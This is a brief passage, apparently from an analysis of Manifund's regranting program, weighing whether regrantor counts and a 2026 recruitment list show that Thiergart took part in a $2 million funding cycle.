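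According to the same post, 13 regrantors gave away the $2 million. The index lists 14 names for the cycle, or 12 without the two people who gave only $100 each, so the post's count doesn't help establish whether Manifund included Thiergart.

Thiergart's absence from Manifund's 2026 list of people it hoped to recruit means little, because the list also omits Hobbhahn, Mangla and Bates, who together gave away more than $280,000.
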